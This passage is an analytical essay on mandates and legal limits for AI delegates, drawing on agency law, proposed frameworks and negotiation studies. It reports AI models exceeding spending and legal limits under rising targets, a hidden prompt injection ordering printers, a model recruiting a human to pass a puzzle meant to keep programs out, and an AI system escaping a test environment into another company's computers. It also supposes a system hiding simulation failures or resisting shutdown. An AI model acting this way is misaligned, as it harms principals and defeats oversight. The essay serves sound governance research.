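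In their scheme, authority depends on the stakes and on the delegate's record. A delegate could hold standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. Sending an email counts as irreversible, unlike drafting one. In health care or critical infrastructure, the delegate would get permission only when needed and only for the task at hand, sometimes only after a person approved. Delegates with a poor or short record would face transaction caps and compulsory oversight, and those with a good record would work more freely.

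Companies promote people in roughly this way, giving a higher cap to a regional manager who has handled small contracts well. Raising the cap is riskier with AI systems, which can manage a hard task and then fail an easy one. Tomašev and colleagues also recognize that a delegate could build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Their framework is a design, and they report no trial of it.

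Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal definition of the limits themselves. A *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that a principal has authorized in advance:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A is everything the delegate could do, and an action a belongs to the envelope D only if it is part of the task (σ), rests on permitted evidence (ε), follows a permitted procedure (π) and is something the institution lets this actor do (ι). In their example, a delegate rebooking a business trip may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is at most $200. If the delegate relied on an outdated travel policy, the booking falls outside the envelope whatever the fare.

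Software often has to estimate whether the conditions hold. Armesto and Kolb therefore let the principal require more confidence for more serious actions. Suppose a delegate must be 95% sure before it holds a fare and 99.9% sure before it buys a nonrefundable ticket. At 98% it may hold the fare but not buy the ticket. The rule depends on accurate estimates, because an overconfident system would pass the threshold too often.

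Adding a stricter condition can only shrink the envelope, so a principal can tighten a mandate without allowing anything new. But actions that are allowed one at a time may still be unacceptable together. Ten rebookings at $190 extra each pass the $200 test but together cost an extra $1,900. Armesto and Kolb add a condition on the whole sequence of actions, which expresses a cumulative cap in set notation. They present the framework as a research agenda and have not tested it.

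### Cumulative caps enforced before payment

A cumulative cap works for people because checking it takes only arithmetic. With human agents, people often add up the payments only when a statement arrives. Software can do this before every payment, so the cap carries over to AI delegates and works better for them than for human agents.

The main difficulty arises when an AI delegate divides its work among others. If it has $1,000 left and gives three others budgets of $500 each, no single budget exceeds $1,000, but together they can spend $1,500. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that the budgets add up to no more than the first delegate has left, and that the system update the balance in one step so that two simultaneous requests cannot claim the same money. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for purchases by AI delegates, also deducts each payment from every budget above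 it in the chain.

A cap can limit things other than spending. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes six ceilings for a working session, including one on irreversible effects. A principal could let a delegate send at most five emails a day to outsiders, whatever they cost. The system running the delegates keeps the count, so a delegate cannot negotiate a higher limit.

### Sub-delegation that only narrows authority

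Human agents generally need the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, partly because nothing physically stops a manager from telling his assistant to do more than he is allowed to do himself. Software can compare the agent's permissions with the subagent's when the agent delegates.

In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a delegate cannot pass on purposes, data, operations or destinations beyond its own, and each handover uses up part of a fixed allowance. For example, a delegate that summarizes confidential contracts can ask another to format the summary and send it to the user, but the system rejects the handover if the first delegate adds an outside web address as a destination. *Mandato* (2026) applies the same principle to oversight, so an act that needed a person's confirmation under the first mandate still needs it under every later one. AESP sends all approval requests to the human principal,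 so a delegate cannot approve what its own subordinate wants to do. Companies separate duties for the same reason.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, prove a stronger property for their model, which records permissions as a network of relationships. An AI delegate can open a file only if two things are true:

- a chain of valid delegations leads to it from a person who may open the file;
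- it is currently working in the part of the organization to which the file belongs.

Every permission therefore traces back to a human who holds it. If a junior accountant cannot see the payroll, neither can her AI delegate or anything it appoints. The rule also limits the damage from instructions hidden in documents. A delegate that may only read design documents cannot change the company's code, even if one of those documents contains instructions to do so.

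The weak point is deciding what counts as "narrower". Software can easily check that reading one customer's case is narrower than reading them all. It is harder to check whether buying a coffee machine falls within "buying office supplies", and Ibrahim and Li leave such comparisons to each field.

Narrowing a subordinate's authority also does not settle who pays for its mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*, points in a long chain of delegation where a delegate must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Agency law likewise makes an agent responsible for a subagent, but an AI delegate can accept liability only if a company with money backs it.

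### Expiry and revocation

Revoking a human agent's authority takes effect only when the people involved hear of it. Trist's recall took about six weeks to reach him, and a dismissed manager can bind the shop until its suppliers find out. If a system checks permission before every act, revocation takes effect at the next act. In Ibrahim and Li's model, revoking one delegation also revokes all authority that depended on it. In their largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, half the checks took less than 7 milliseconds, although the average check took more than twice as long as without the AI delegates.

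An AI delegate that has lost contact may not learn of the cancellation. AOS therefore makes high-risk powers expire after a short time unless the system renews them. The right length of time depends on how quickly the delegate can do harm. Even a five-minute permission would have let Knight Capital's software build up hundreds of millions of dollars of unwanted positions, so these powers need a cap on amount as well as an expiry time.

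Canceling authority should also stop pending orders, as *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends, but it cannot undo a contract the delegate has already made. With those two additions, this design works better in software than it did for people.

### Specific grants

Specific grants work for families because the list is short and a bank clerk can recognize most of the acts on it. They suit software well when an act has its own function. If placing an order and signing a contract are separate functions, the principal can leave out the signing function so that the delegate cannot call it. *Delegation Rights* adds that permission for one task should not become a general license to act in the user's account.

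Many acts that a principal would want to restrict, though, use the same channel as harmless ones. An AI delegate that can send email can write "we accept your offer", which may commit a company to a purchase, and the mail server will send it like any other message. The clerk who could not tell a gift to a grandson from a payment for the grandson's tuition had the same problem. Specific grants of authority therefore carry over only partly to AI delegates. A principal can make them cover more acts by creating separate channels, for instance by letting the delegate draft messages to suppliers but not send them.

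### Visible proof of authority

Full powers and the German commercial register are good evidence of an agent's authority because they do not depend on the agent's word. A digital signature can provide the same assurance. The principal signs the mandate with a secret key, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed a word. AP2, a payment protocol for AI delegates, uses mandates signed this way. When one delegate appoints another, *Mandato* requires checking every signature in the chain.

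Desai and Riedl see this as an advantage over human agents. The law relies mostly on fear of liability to make human agents disclose whom they work for, but a seller's system can reject any order that lacks this information.

The proof could reveal too much. A landlord who reads that a tenant's delegate may pay $6,000 a month is unlikely to ask for less. Hiding the figure but letting the landlord's system check whether a given rent is within the delegate's authority would not help, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to locate a ceiling between $0 and $10,000 to within $10. The proof should cover only a price that the two sides have already agreed on. With that precaution, the design carries over to AI delegates, provided that sellers check the proof.

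### Agreements left open for confirmation

Signing *ad referendum* and holding a union vote work because the other side knows the deal is not final and such decisions are rare enough for the principal to study them. An AI delegate can also tell a landlord that a deal is not final, but it can ask its principal for approval fifty times a day. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without thought. They propose letting routine steps pass and, when something is uncertain, demanding more attention from the approver, for example by requiring a written reason.

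Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring how often a review changes the outcome or confirms a point where the rules required approval. If a manager has approved 200 optional requests without changing any, either most of the requests were unnecessary or she has stopped reading them.

Confirmation must also not depend on the delegate remembering to ask. OpenAI's Operator, an early AI delegate, was supposed to ask before any significant action. In 2025 it bought a Washington Post reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without consulting him. A payment account that required his approval would have stopped the order. Confirmation carries over to AI delegates for a few large commitments, but spending caps work better for small purchases such as groceries.

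### A mandate for office supplies and a lease

Suppose an architecture firm wants an AI delegate to buy its office supplies and negotiate a lease on a larger office. The managing partner begins with a wish: keep us stocked, don't overspend and find us somewhere bigger. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), turning such wishes into caps and confirmation rules is one of the first places where delegation can fail. She might write these clauses:

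| Clause | Human precedent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buy paper, toner, cleaning products and kitchen supplies | Limited power of attorney | The payment account, by product category |
| 2. Spend at most $300 per order and $1,500 in any 30 days, including tax and delivery; orders from one vendor within a week count as one | Purchase cards, with a cumulative cap | The payment account, before it releases money |
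| 3. Buy no furniture, gift cards or subscriptions unless a partner names the item | Specific grants in a power of attorney | The payment account; a partner decides unclear cases |
| 4. Negotiate a lease of up to three years, and tell landlords at the start that only a partner's signature binds the firm | Signature *ad referendum*, union votes | The landlord has notice, and the delegate cannot use the firm's signature |
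| 5. Agree to no more than $6,000 a month, and keep that figure secret | Diplomats' instructions, proxy bids | A partner checks the rent; nothing outside the delegate protects the secret |
| 6. Hand on price searches, but not buying or negotiating | Sub-delegation with consent | A comparison of permissions at each handover |
| 7. Stop on March 31, or when a partner cancels the mandate | A broker's one-day discretion, revocation of a power of attorney | A check before each act |
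| 8. Show suppliers a signed copy of clauses 1 to 3 | Full powers, the commercial register | The supplier's check of the signature |
| 9. Make sure nobody runs out of supplies and staff can reach the new office by public transport, without exceeding any other clause | Commander's intent, within rules of engagement | The delegate's own judgment |
| 10. Send a partner the list of purchases every month | Approving officials | The partner, within a week |

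The delegate orders $280 of toner on Monday and tries to order another $280 from the same vendor on Wednesday. The account adds the two orders together and refers the $560 purchase to the partner, who may find that a printer really is out of toner. The delegate also has to ask before buying a half-price chair at $150, because it is furniture, even though it is below the cap. A second AI system, which compares toner prices but cannot buy anything, opens a web page with a hidden instruction to order 50 printers. It could still pass on a false price, but the firm could lose at most about $3,000 on supplies before the partner reads the first list.

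A landlord then offers an office for $5,800 a month if the firm accepts today. The rent is below the ceiling, but it comes to $208,800 over three years. The delegate can settle the wording and alert the partner, who can sign that day or take longer to read the lease and risk losing the office.

The secret ceiling is the clause most likely to fail, because the delegate needs the figure to bargain and a skillful landlord might get the delegate to reveal it. The partner could instead give the delegate a ceiling of $5,500 and let it ask her about anything higher. If that figure leaks, the landlord learns only what the delegate may accept without asking her, and may even lower the rent to meet it.

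## Where the human designs fail for AI delegates

Nearly all the clauses in the architecture firm's mandate come from arrangements made for people. Those arrangements rely on qualities that are seldom written down and that an AI delegate may lack, such as a fear of losing the job and a rough idea of what the principal would never want. Some of the resulting problems are shrinking as models improve, but others have little to do with how good the model is.

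### Nobody to sue or dismiss

When the shop owner refused her manager's $8,000 order, the supplier could seek compensation from the manager. If an AI delegate had placed the order, the supplier could have sought compensation only from the owner or the company behind the delegate. The risk of having to pay for an unauthorized order also gives a human manager a good reason not to sign it.

DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that engineers cannot recreate this effect in software. After an AI system causes harm, they can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, which may prevent a repeat. But the system had no career or savings at stake when it chose what to do. Giving it something to lose could make matters worse, because a system that valued its own survival might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown.

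Nobody punishes an autopilot either. The law holds the companies that build and use it responsible, and they have plenty to lose. DeBardeleben largely accepts this argument, but points out that a company's fear of a lawsuit helps only if it leads the company to put controls in place before anything goes wrong. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on AI systems and agency law, warns that companies may also protect themselves by discarding records or splitting a system across jurisdictions so that blame is hard to place. Courts could discourage this by presuming that a company without records was at fault.

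Desai and Riedl reply that banks' and sellers' systems can reject a forbidden act. That prevents an order above the cap but does little about poor work within the limits. A human negotiator who accepts the first rent below $6,000 may lose the client's next job. The architecture firm could switch to another company's AI delegate, but only if it noticed that the first one had bargained badly.

### Whose interests the delegate serves

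The law expects a human agent to put the principal's interests first. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) finds only limited evidence that AI systems pursue interests of their own. But he notes that for-profit companies develop the most advanced systems, so users cannot count on the same loyalty from them.

Several companies may shape one delegate. One trains the model, another hosts it and adds standing instructions, and a third builds a product around it and adds its own instructions. The user's request comes last, and the developer's instructions override it where they conflict. A company that supplies a tool, such as a hotel search, can also steer the delegate by choosing which results to list first.

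*Agents Aren't Agents* describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, whose AI delegates offer novelists' manuscripts to publishers. A novelist asks for the best deal and sees only the offers that come back, but LitAI has told the delegate to favor its partner publishers. This would normally breach LitAI's duty of loyalty, but its terms of service, which she probably accepted without reading, may narrow that duty. Lawyers and real estate agents have some duties that no contract can remove, but most services that manage email or make sales have no such duties.

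Complete loyalty to the user would also cause problems. If a homeowner asks for a sales description that calls a cracked house "well-maintained", a human real estate agent may refuse because she could lose her license. An AI delegate refuses only if its developer has trained or instructed it to, so one that served the homeowner alone would write the false description. The user has good reason to accept the developer's rules against fraud, but not its rules about which publishers to favor. Kolt suggests requiring AI systems to disclose conflicts of interest, and raises the possibility of presuming them disloyal unless they can explain how their actions serve the user.

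A developer can also bias a negotiation without meaning to. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had AI models negotiate supply contracts with one another under a common set of instructions. When the same model played both sides, the buyer received on average 40% of the joint gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the three companies' top models faced each other, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain as a seller. The researchers could not tell what caused these differences. A business that chose Qwen3-Max for its low price might not realize that the model is a soft negotiator. Principals still have considerable influence, since telling a model how patient to be changed the division more than the choice of company did.

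### What nobody wrote down

Implied authority lets a manager arrange delivery without asking and also stops him from doing things the owner never thought to forbid. Kolt discusses an AI system told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify which customers the system may target or how it may market the goods. With a human agent, the principal can leave much of this out because the duty of loyalty forbids exploiting the gaps. Without that duty, she would have to write a much longer mandate.

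DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives an example from scientific computing in which an AI system has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The system could make the simulation finish by loosening the required precision or dropping the check that reports the failure. Either step would complete the task as worded but hide the evidence that the scientists need. A human colleague would know this without being told, but FINRA warned that AI systems may lack this kind of tacit knowledge.

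These models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they probably know that scientists shouldn't hide failed checks. But DeBardeleben argues that a system can foresee the harm and still choose the shortcut if its developers rewarded it strongly enough for finishing. Some knowledge is also too local to appear in any training data. The architecture firm's staff may all know that one partner has fallen out with a certain furniture dealer. A new employee would hear about it over lunch, but someone would have to tell the delegate.

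Kolt suggests training AI systems to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. But a delegate that asks twenty questions about one order of toner saves its principal little work. It would be more sensible to ask only when a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo.

### Whose contract it is

An AI delegate is not a legal person, so the law has to attribute its acts to somebody. American legislators have already addressed this for simpler programs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted in some form, uses the term *electronic agent* for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under that Act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody on either side was aware of it. The official comments treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), a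 court may not reject a contract merely because a program helped to make it, as long as the program's act is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The E-SIGN Act does not define when that condition holds.

Treating the delegate as a tool can be harsher on the principal than agency law. Suppose the architecture firm's delegate orders $8,000 of toner from a supplier that has not seen the mandate. If an employee had placed the order, the supplier would need to show that he had actual authority, or that the firm had given the supplier reason to think he did. If the delegate is only a tool, the firm has in effect placed the order itself, so the supplier doesn't need to show authority. The 1999 act lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's program, for example if the program offered no chance to correct a typing error. That rule doesn't help a principal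 whose own delegate made the mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) offers a gentler rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's act counts as the act of the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the result is unexpected. But the other side cannot rely on the act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A supplier that knows the firm has ten employees could hardly rely on an order for 500 printers, but it would have a much better case for relying on the $8,000 toner order. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's judges applied the law of mistake to a similar problem, asking what the programmer had known.

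The best-known decision about an AI system's statements is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, and Air Canada refused to give him the reduction.

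Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

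The decision is well known but narrow. The tribunal awarded damages for a careless false statement. It did not discuss apparent authority or hold that the chatbot had made a contract, and other courts need not follow the decision.

A human agent usually cannot create apparent authority through their own statements, because the outsider's belief must rest on something the principal said or did. That rule assumes that the agent and the principal are different speakers. If a court follows the Civil Resolution Tribunal and treats a chatbot's words as the company's own, an AI delegate that tells customers it can approve refunds of up to $5,000 might create apparent authority to do so, because the company would be treated as having made the statement.

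The answer should probably depend on what the principal told outsiders and where it put the delegate. An airline that makes a chatbot the main way to ask about refunds gives customers a reason to believe the chatbot's answers. The architecture firm's delegate, by contrast, shows suppliers a signed copy of the $300 cap. A supplier that has read it cannot reasonably rely on the delegate's claim that a partner has raised the cap, and should ask the partner.

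Other recent cases have not settled the point. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. The paper also describes a lawsuit California filed against the OpenAI Foundation on November 16, 2026. The suit concerns the safeguards on OpenAI's models and the company's public statements about safety, so it may do little to clarify who is bound by an AI delegate's contract.

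### How often AI delegates exceed their limits

Four groups of researchers have given AI models limits in simulated deals and counted how often the models broke them. The rates are not directly comparable because the groups set different limits and counted violations differently.

| Study | Limit | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A buyer's budget | 9 | 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) | 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
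| Zhang and colleagues | The worst acceptable price, and the rules of the negotiation | 13 | 0% (seven models) | 2.06% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| Liang and Xu | No contract with an expected loss | 9 | 0% (three top models) | 36.2% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Ling and colleagues | Legal and institutional rules | 8 | 8.5% (GLM-5) | 40.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) |

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had older models bargain over real products, including cars and houses. They told each buyer model to reject any price above its budget, and they tested five budget levels. For a car with a list price of $25,000 and a wholesale cost of $20,000, the budgets would have been $30,000, $25,000, $22,500, $20,000 and $16,000. No model exceeded the two largest budgets, but some exceeded tighter ones, including the smallest, which no seller could meet without a loss. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator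 overall but exceeded its budget 2.73% of the time, far more often than GPT-4o-mini.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test, TERMS-Bench, in which thirteen models each negotiated 1,800 times against a simulated opponent. In a third of the negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides. Seven models never committed a serious violation. GLM-5.1 was among the best bargainers but broke a rule in 1.33% of negotiations. GPT-4o-mini broke no rules but reached a deal in only 52% of the cases where one was possible.

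A clean record over 1,800 negotiations is reassuring but does not prove that a model is safe. A model that broke its limit once in 600 negotiations would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,800 without a violation. At that rate, a company that ran 100,000 negotiations a year would see about 170 breaches. A payment system that checks the price costs almost nothing compared with those breaches.

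GPT-4o-mini did well in both of these tests but had the worst result in Liang and Xu's. When it played both sides, one of them accepted a loss-making contract in 36.2% of negotiations, although the instructions forbade this. It probably failed because the limit required a calculation. Suppose a buyer can resell goods at $60 each and expects demand of about 80 units, give or take 10. If it orders 80, it will sell only about 76 on average, because it will have some left over when demand is low but can't sell more than 80 when demand is high. Its expected revenue is therefore about $4,560. A model that multiplies 80 by $60 gets $4,800 and may accept a price of $4,700 for the order, which loses about $140 on average.

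Models that can reason step by step before answering made this mistake much less often. The three top models never accepted a loss when they negotiated with themselves. When they faced one another, they agreed to three loss-making contracts in 1,440 negotiations, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. A principal who uses a weaker model should do the calculation herself and give the model a plain maximum price.

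### Targets that conflict with limits

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, November 2026) reports the most worrying results. The study put eight models in simulated jobs such as managing a fund, setting wages and running a sales platform. The models acted through software tools, so the researchers could see what they did as well as what they said.

In one set of cases, a fund could hold only a limited share of its money in a risky asset. None of the eight models made a trade above the limit when the user asked for one outright. But when the user asked only for a high return, two models broke the limit in more than 90% of the trades they made, and two others in more than 30%. A test that checks only whether a model refuses improper requests would have missed these violations.

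The researchers also ran some of the jobs for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. In the fund, all eight models kept to the limit for the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and seven of the eight broke the limit in 90% to 100% of their decisions over the next ten periods. GPT-5.4 reached 100%, although it had broken the rules in only 0.3% of the separate, one-off fund cases. None of the models broke the limit when the target stayed the same.

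The models differed more on wages. The final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages, but GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 never did.

People also cut corners to meet impossible targets, so the designs for human agents already include a partial solution. Soldiers must obey the rules of engagement whatever their mission. A principal can likewise tell an AI delegate to miss a target rather than exceed a limit. Having other software block any trade that would exceed the limit is safer still. The fund results also weaken the case for giving a delegate more freedom because of its good record, since that record may come from a period when the target was easy.

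A delegate can get around limits enforced by software by asking a person to do what it cannot. Kolt cites an OpenAI test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep programs out. The architecture firm's delegate cannot buy a chair through its payment account, but it could email the office manager and ask her to buy one. She would need to know that the request came from the delegate and not from a partner.

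### Keeping a limit secret

Zhu and colleagues told their AI buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when the seller asked early in the conversation. Some sellers then raised their price toward the buyer's budget, even above the list price, and the buyer accepted. The paper gives examples of these leaks but no rate, so models are hard to compare on this.

A high budget can lead a buyer to pay more even if it stays secret. Buyers with larger budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget, although they were told to get the lowest price possible. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets that produced the most and the least bargaining.

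This gives the architecture firm's partner another reason to set the delegate's ceiling at $5,500 instead of $6,000, since the delegate may bargain harder with less to spend. A human negotiator might resent the lack of trust, but the partner doesn't need to worry about an AI delegate's morale. The disadvantage is that the partner has to be available to approve a good office that costs $5,700.

### Checkers that make the same mistake

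DeBardeleben recommends separating duties among AI systems as companies do among employees, so that the system that proposes an act is not the only one approving and auditing it. But using a second copy of the same model as a check may not add much protection.

A second AI system is a weaker check on an AI delegate when both make the same mistakes. Suppose the delegate gets 50 of 1,000 orders wrong, and the system checking them normally misses one error in ten. If its mistakes are independent of the delegate's, about 5 wrong orders get through. But if 30 of the 50 errors come from misreading one clause, and the checker misreads it too, all 30 get through, along with about 2 of the other 20. Citibank's three reviewers similarly shared a misunderstanding of the bank's payment software, but a company that uses one model for everything has this problem in every department.

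Using another company's model as the checker helps only in some cases. In Ling and colleagues' wage test, GPT-5.4 or GLM-5 might have caught the illegal wages that five other models paid. In the fund test, nearly all the models failed at the same point, so a second model with the same target would probably have approved the trades. The researchers tested the models as decision-makers, not as checkers, so both predictions are guesses. They suggest that a checker should not have the delegate's target. One such checker is a program that only compares the trade with the limit.

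Human reviewers are more independent, but they are slow. In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, an AI system broke out of its test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would have needed about 147 hours. *Agents Aren't Agents* calls human review of every step infeasible. It also raises the legal concern that a company can require the user to approve what its AI system does, then argue that any harm was the user's own decision.

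Adding more AI systems can make each one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examined why teams of AI systems can act less safely than a single system on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Systems in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one system as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. An approval matrix does something similar for people by stating who is responsible for each decision.

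### What better models would leave unsolved

Some of these failures would disappear if an AI delegate followed every instruction perfectly. It would never exceed a clear limit or reveal a secret, and it would miss an impossible target rather than break a rule. The best models are already closer to this than weaker ones. In Liang and Xu's study, 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations ended in a loss-making contract, compared with none for the top models. The fund results may already be out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models than those in the four studies, but principals should not assume so until someone repeats the test.

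LitAI's novelist needs a legal remedy, such as a ban on undisclosed payments that terms of service cannot override, because even a perfectly obedient delegate would follow the agency's hidden instruction as faithfully as her own. Better models will not settle who pays for an unauthorized order either. A legislature could decide that a cap binds any supplier whose system has received it, giving principals a reason to send their limits and suppliers a reason to read them.

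Outsiders also need to know whom they are dealing with. Blycha and colleagues point out that today's technical standards can show that an AI system has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorized the act. They propose a public register that ties each AI system to an identified person or company, with legal terms that software checks whenever the system acts. They acknowledge that the design still needs testing. With a register, a supplier would at least know whom to sue. But a claim against a company with no money is worth little, so a legislature that set up a register might also need to require insurance.
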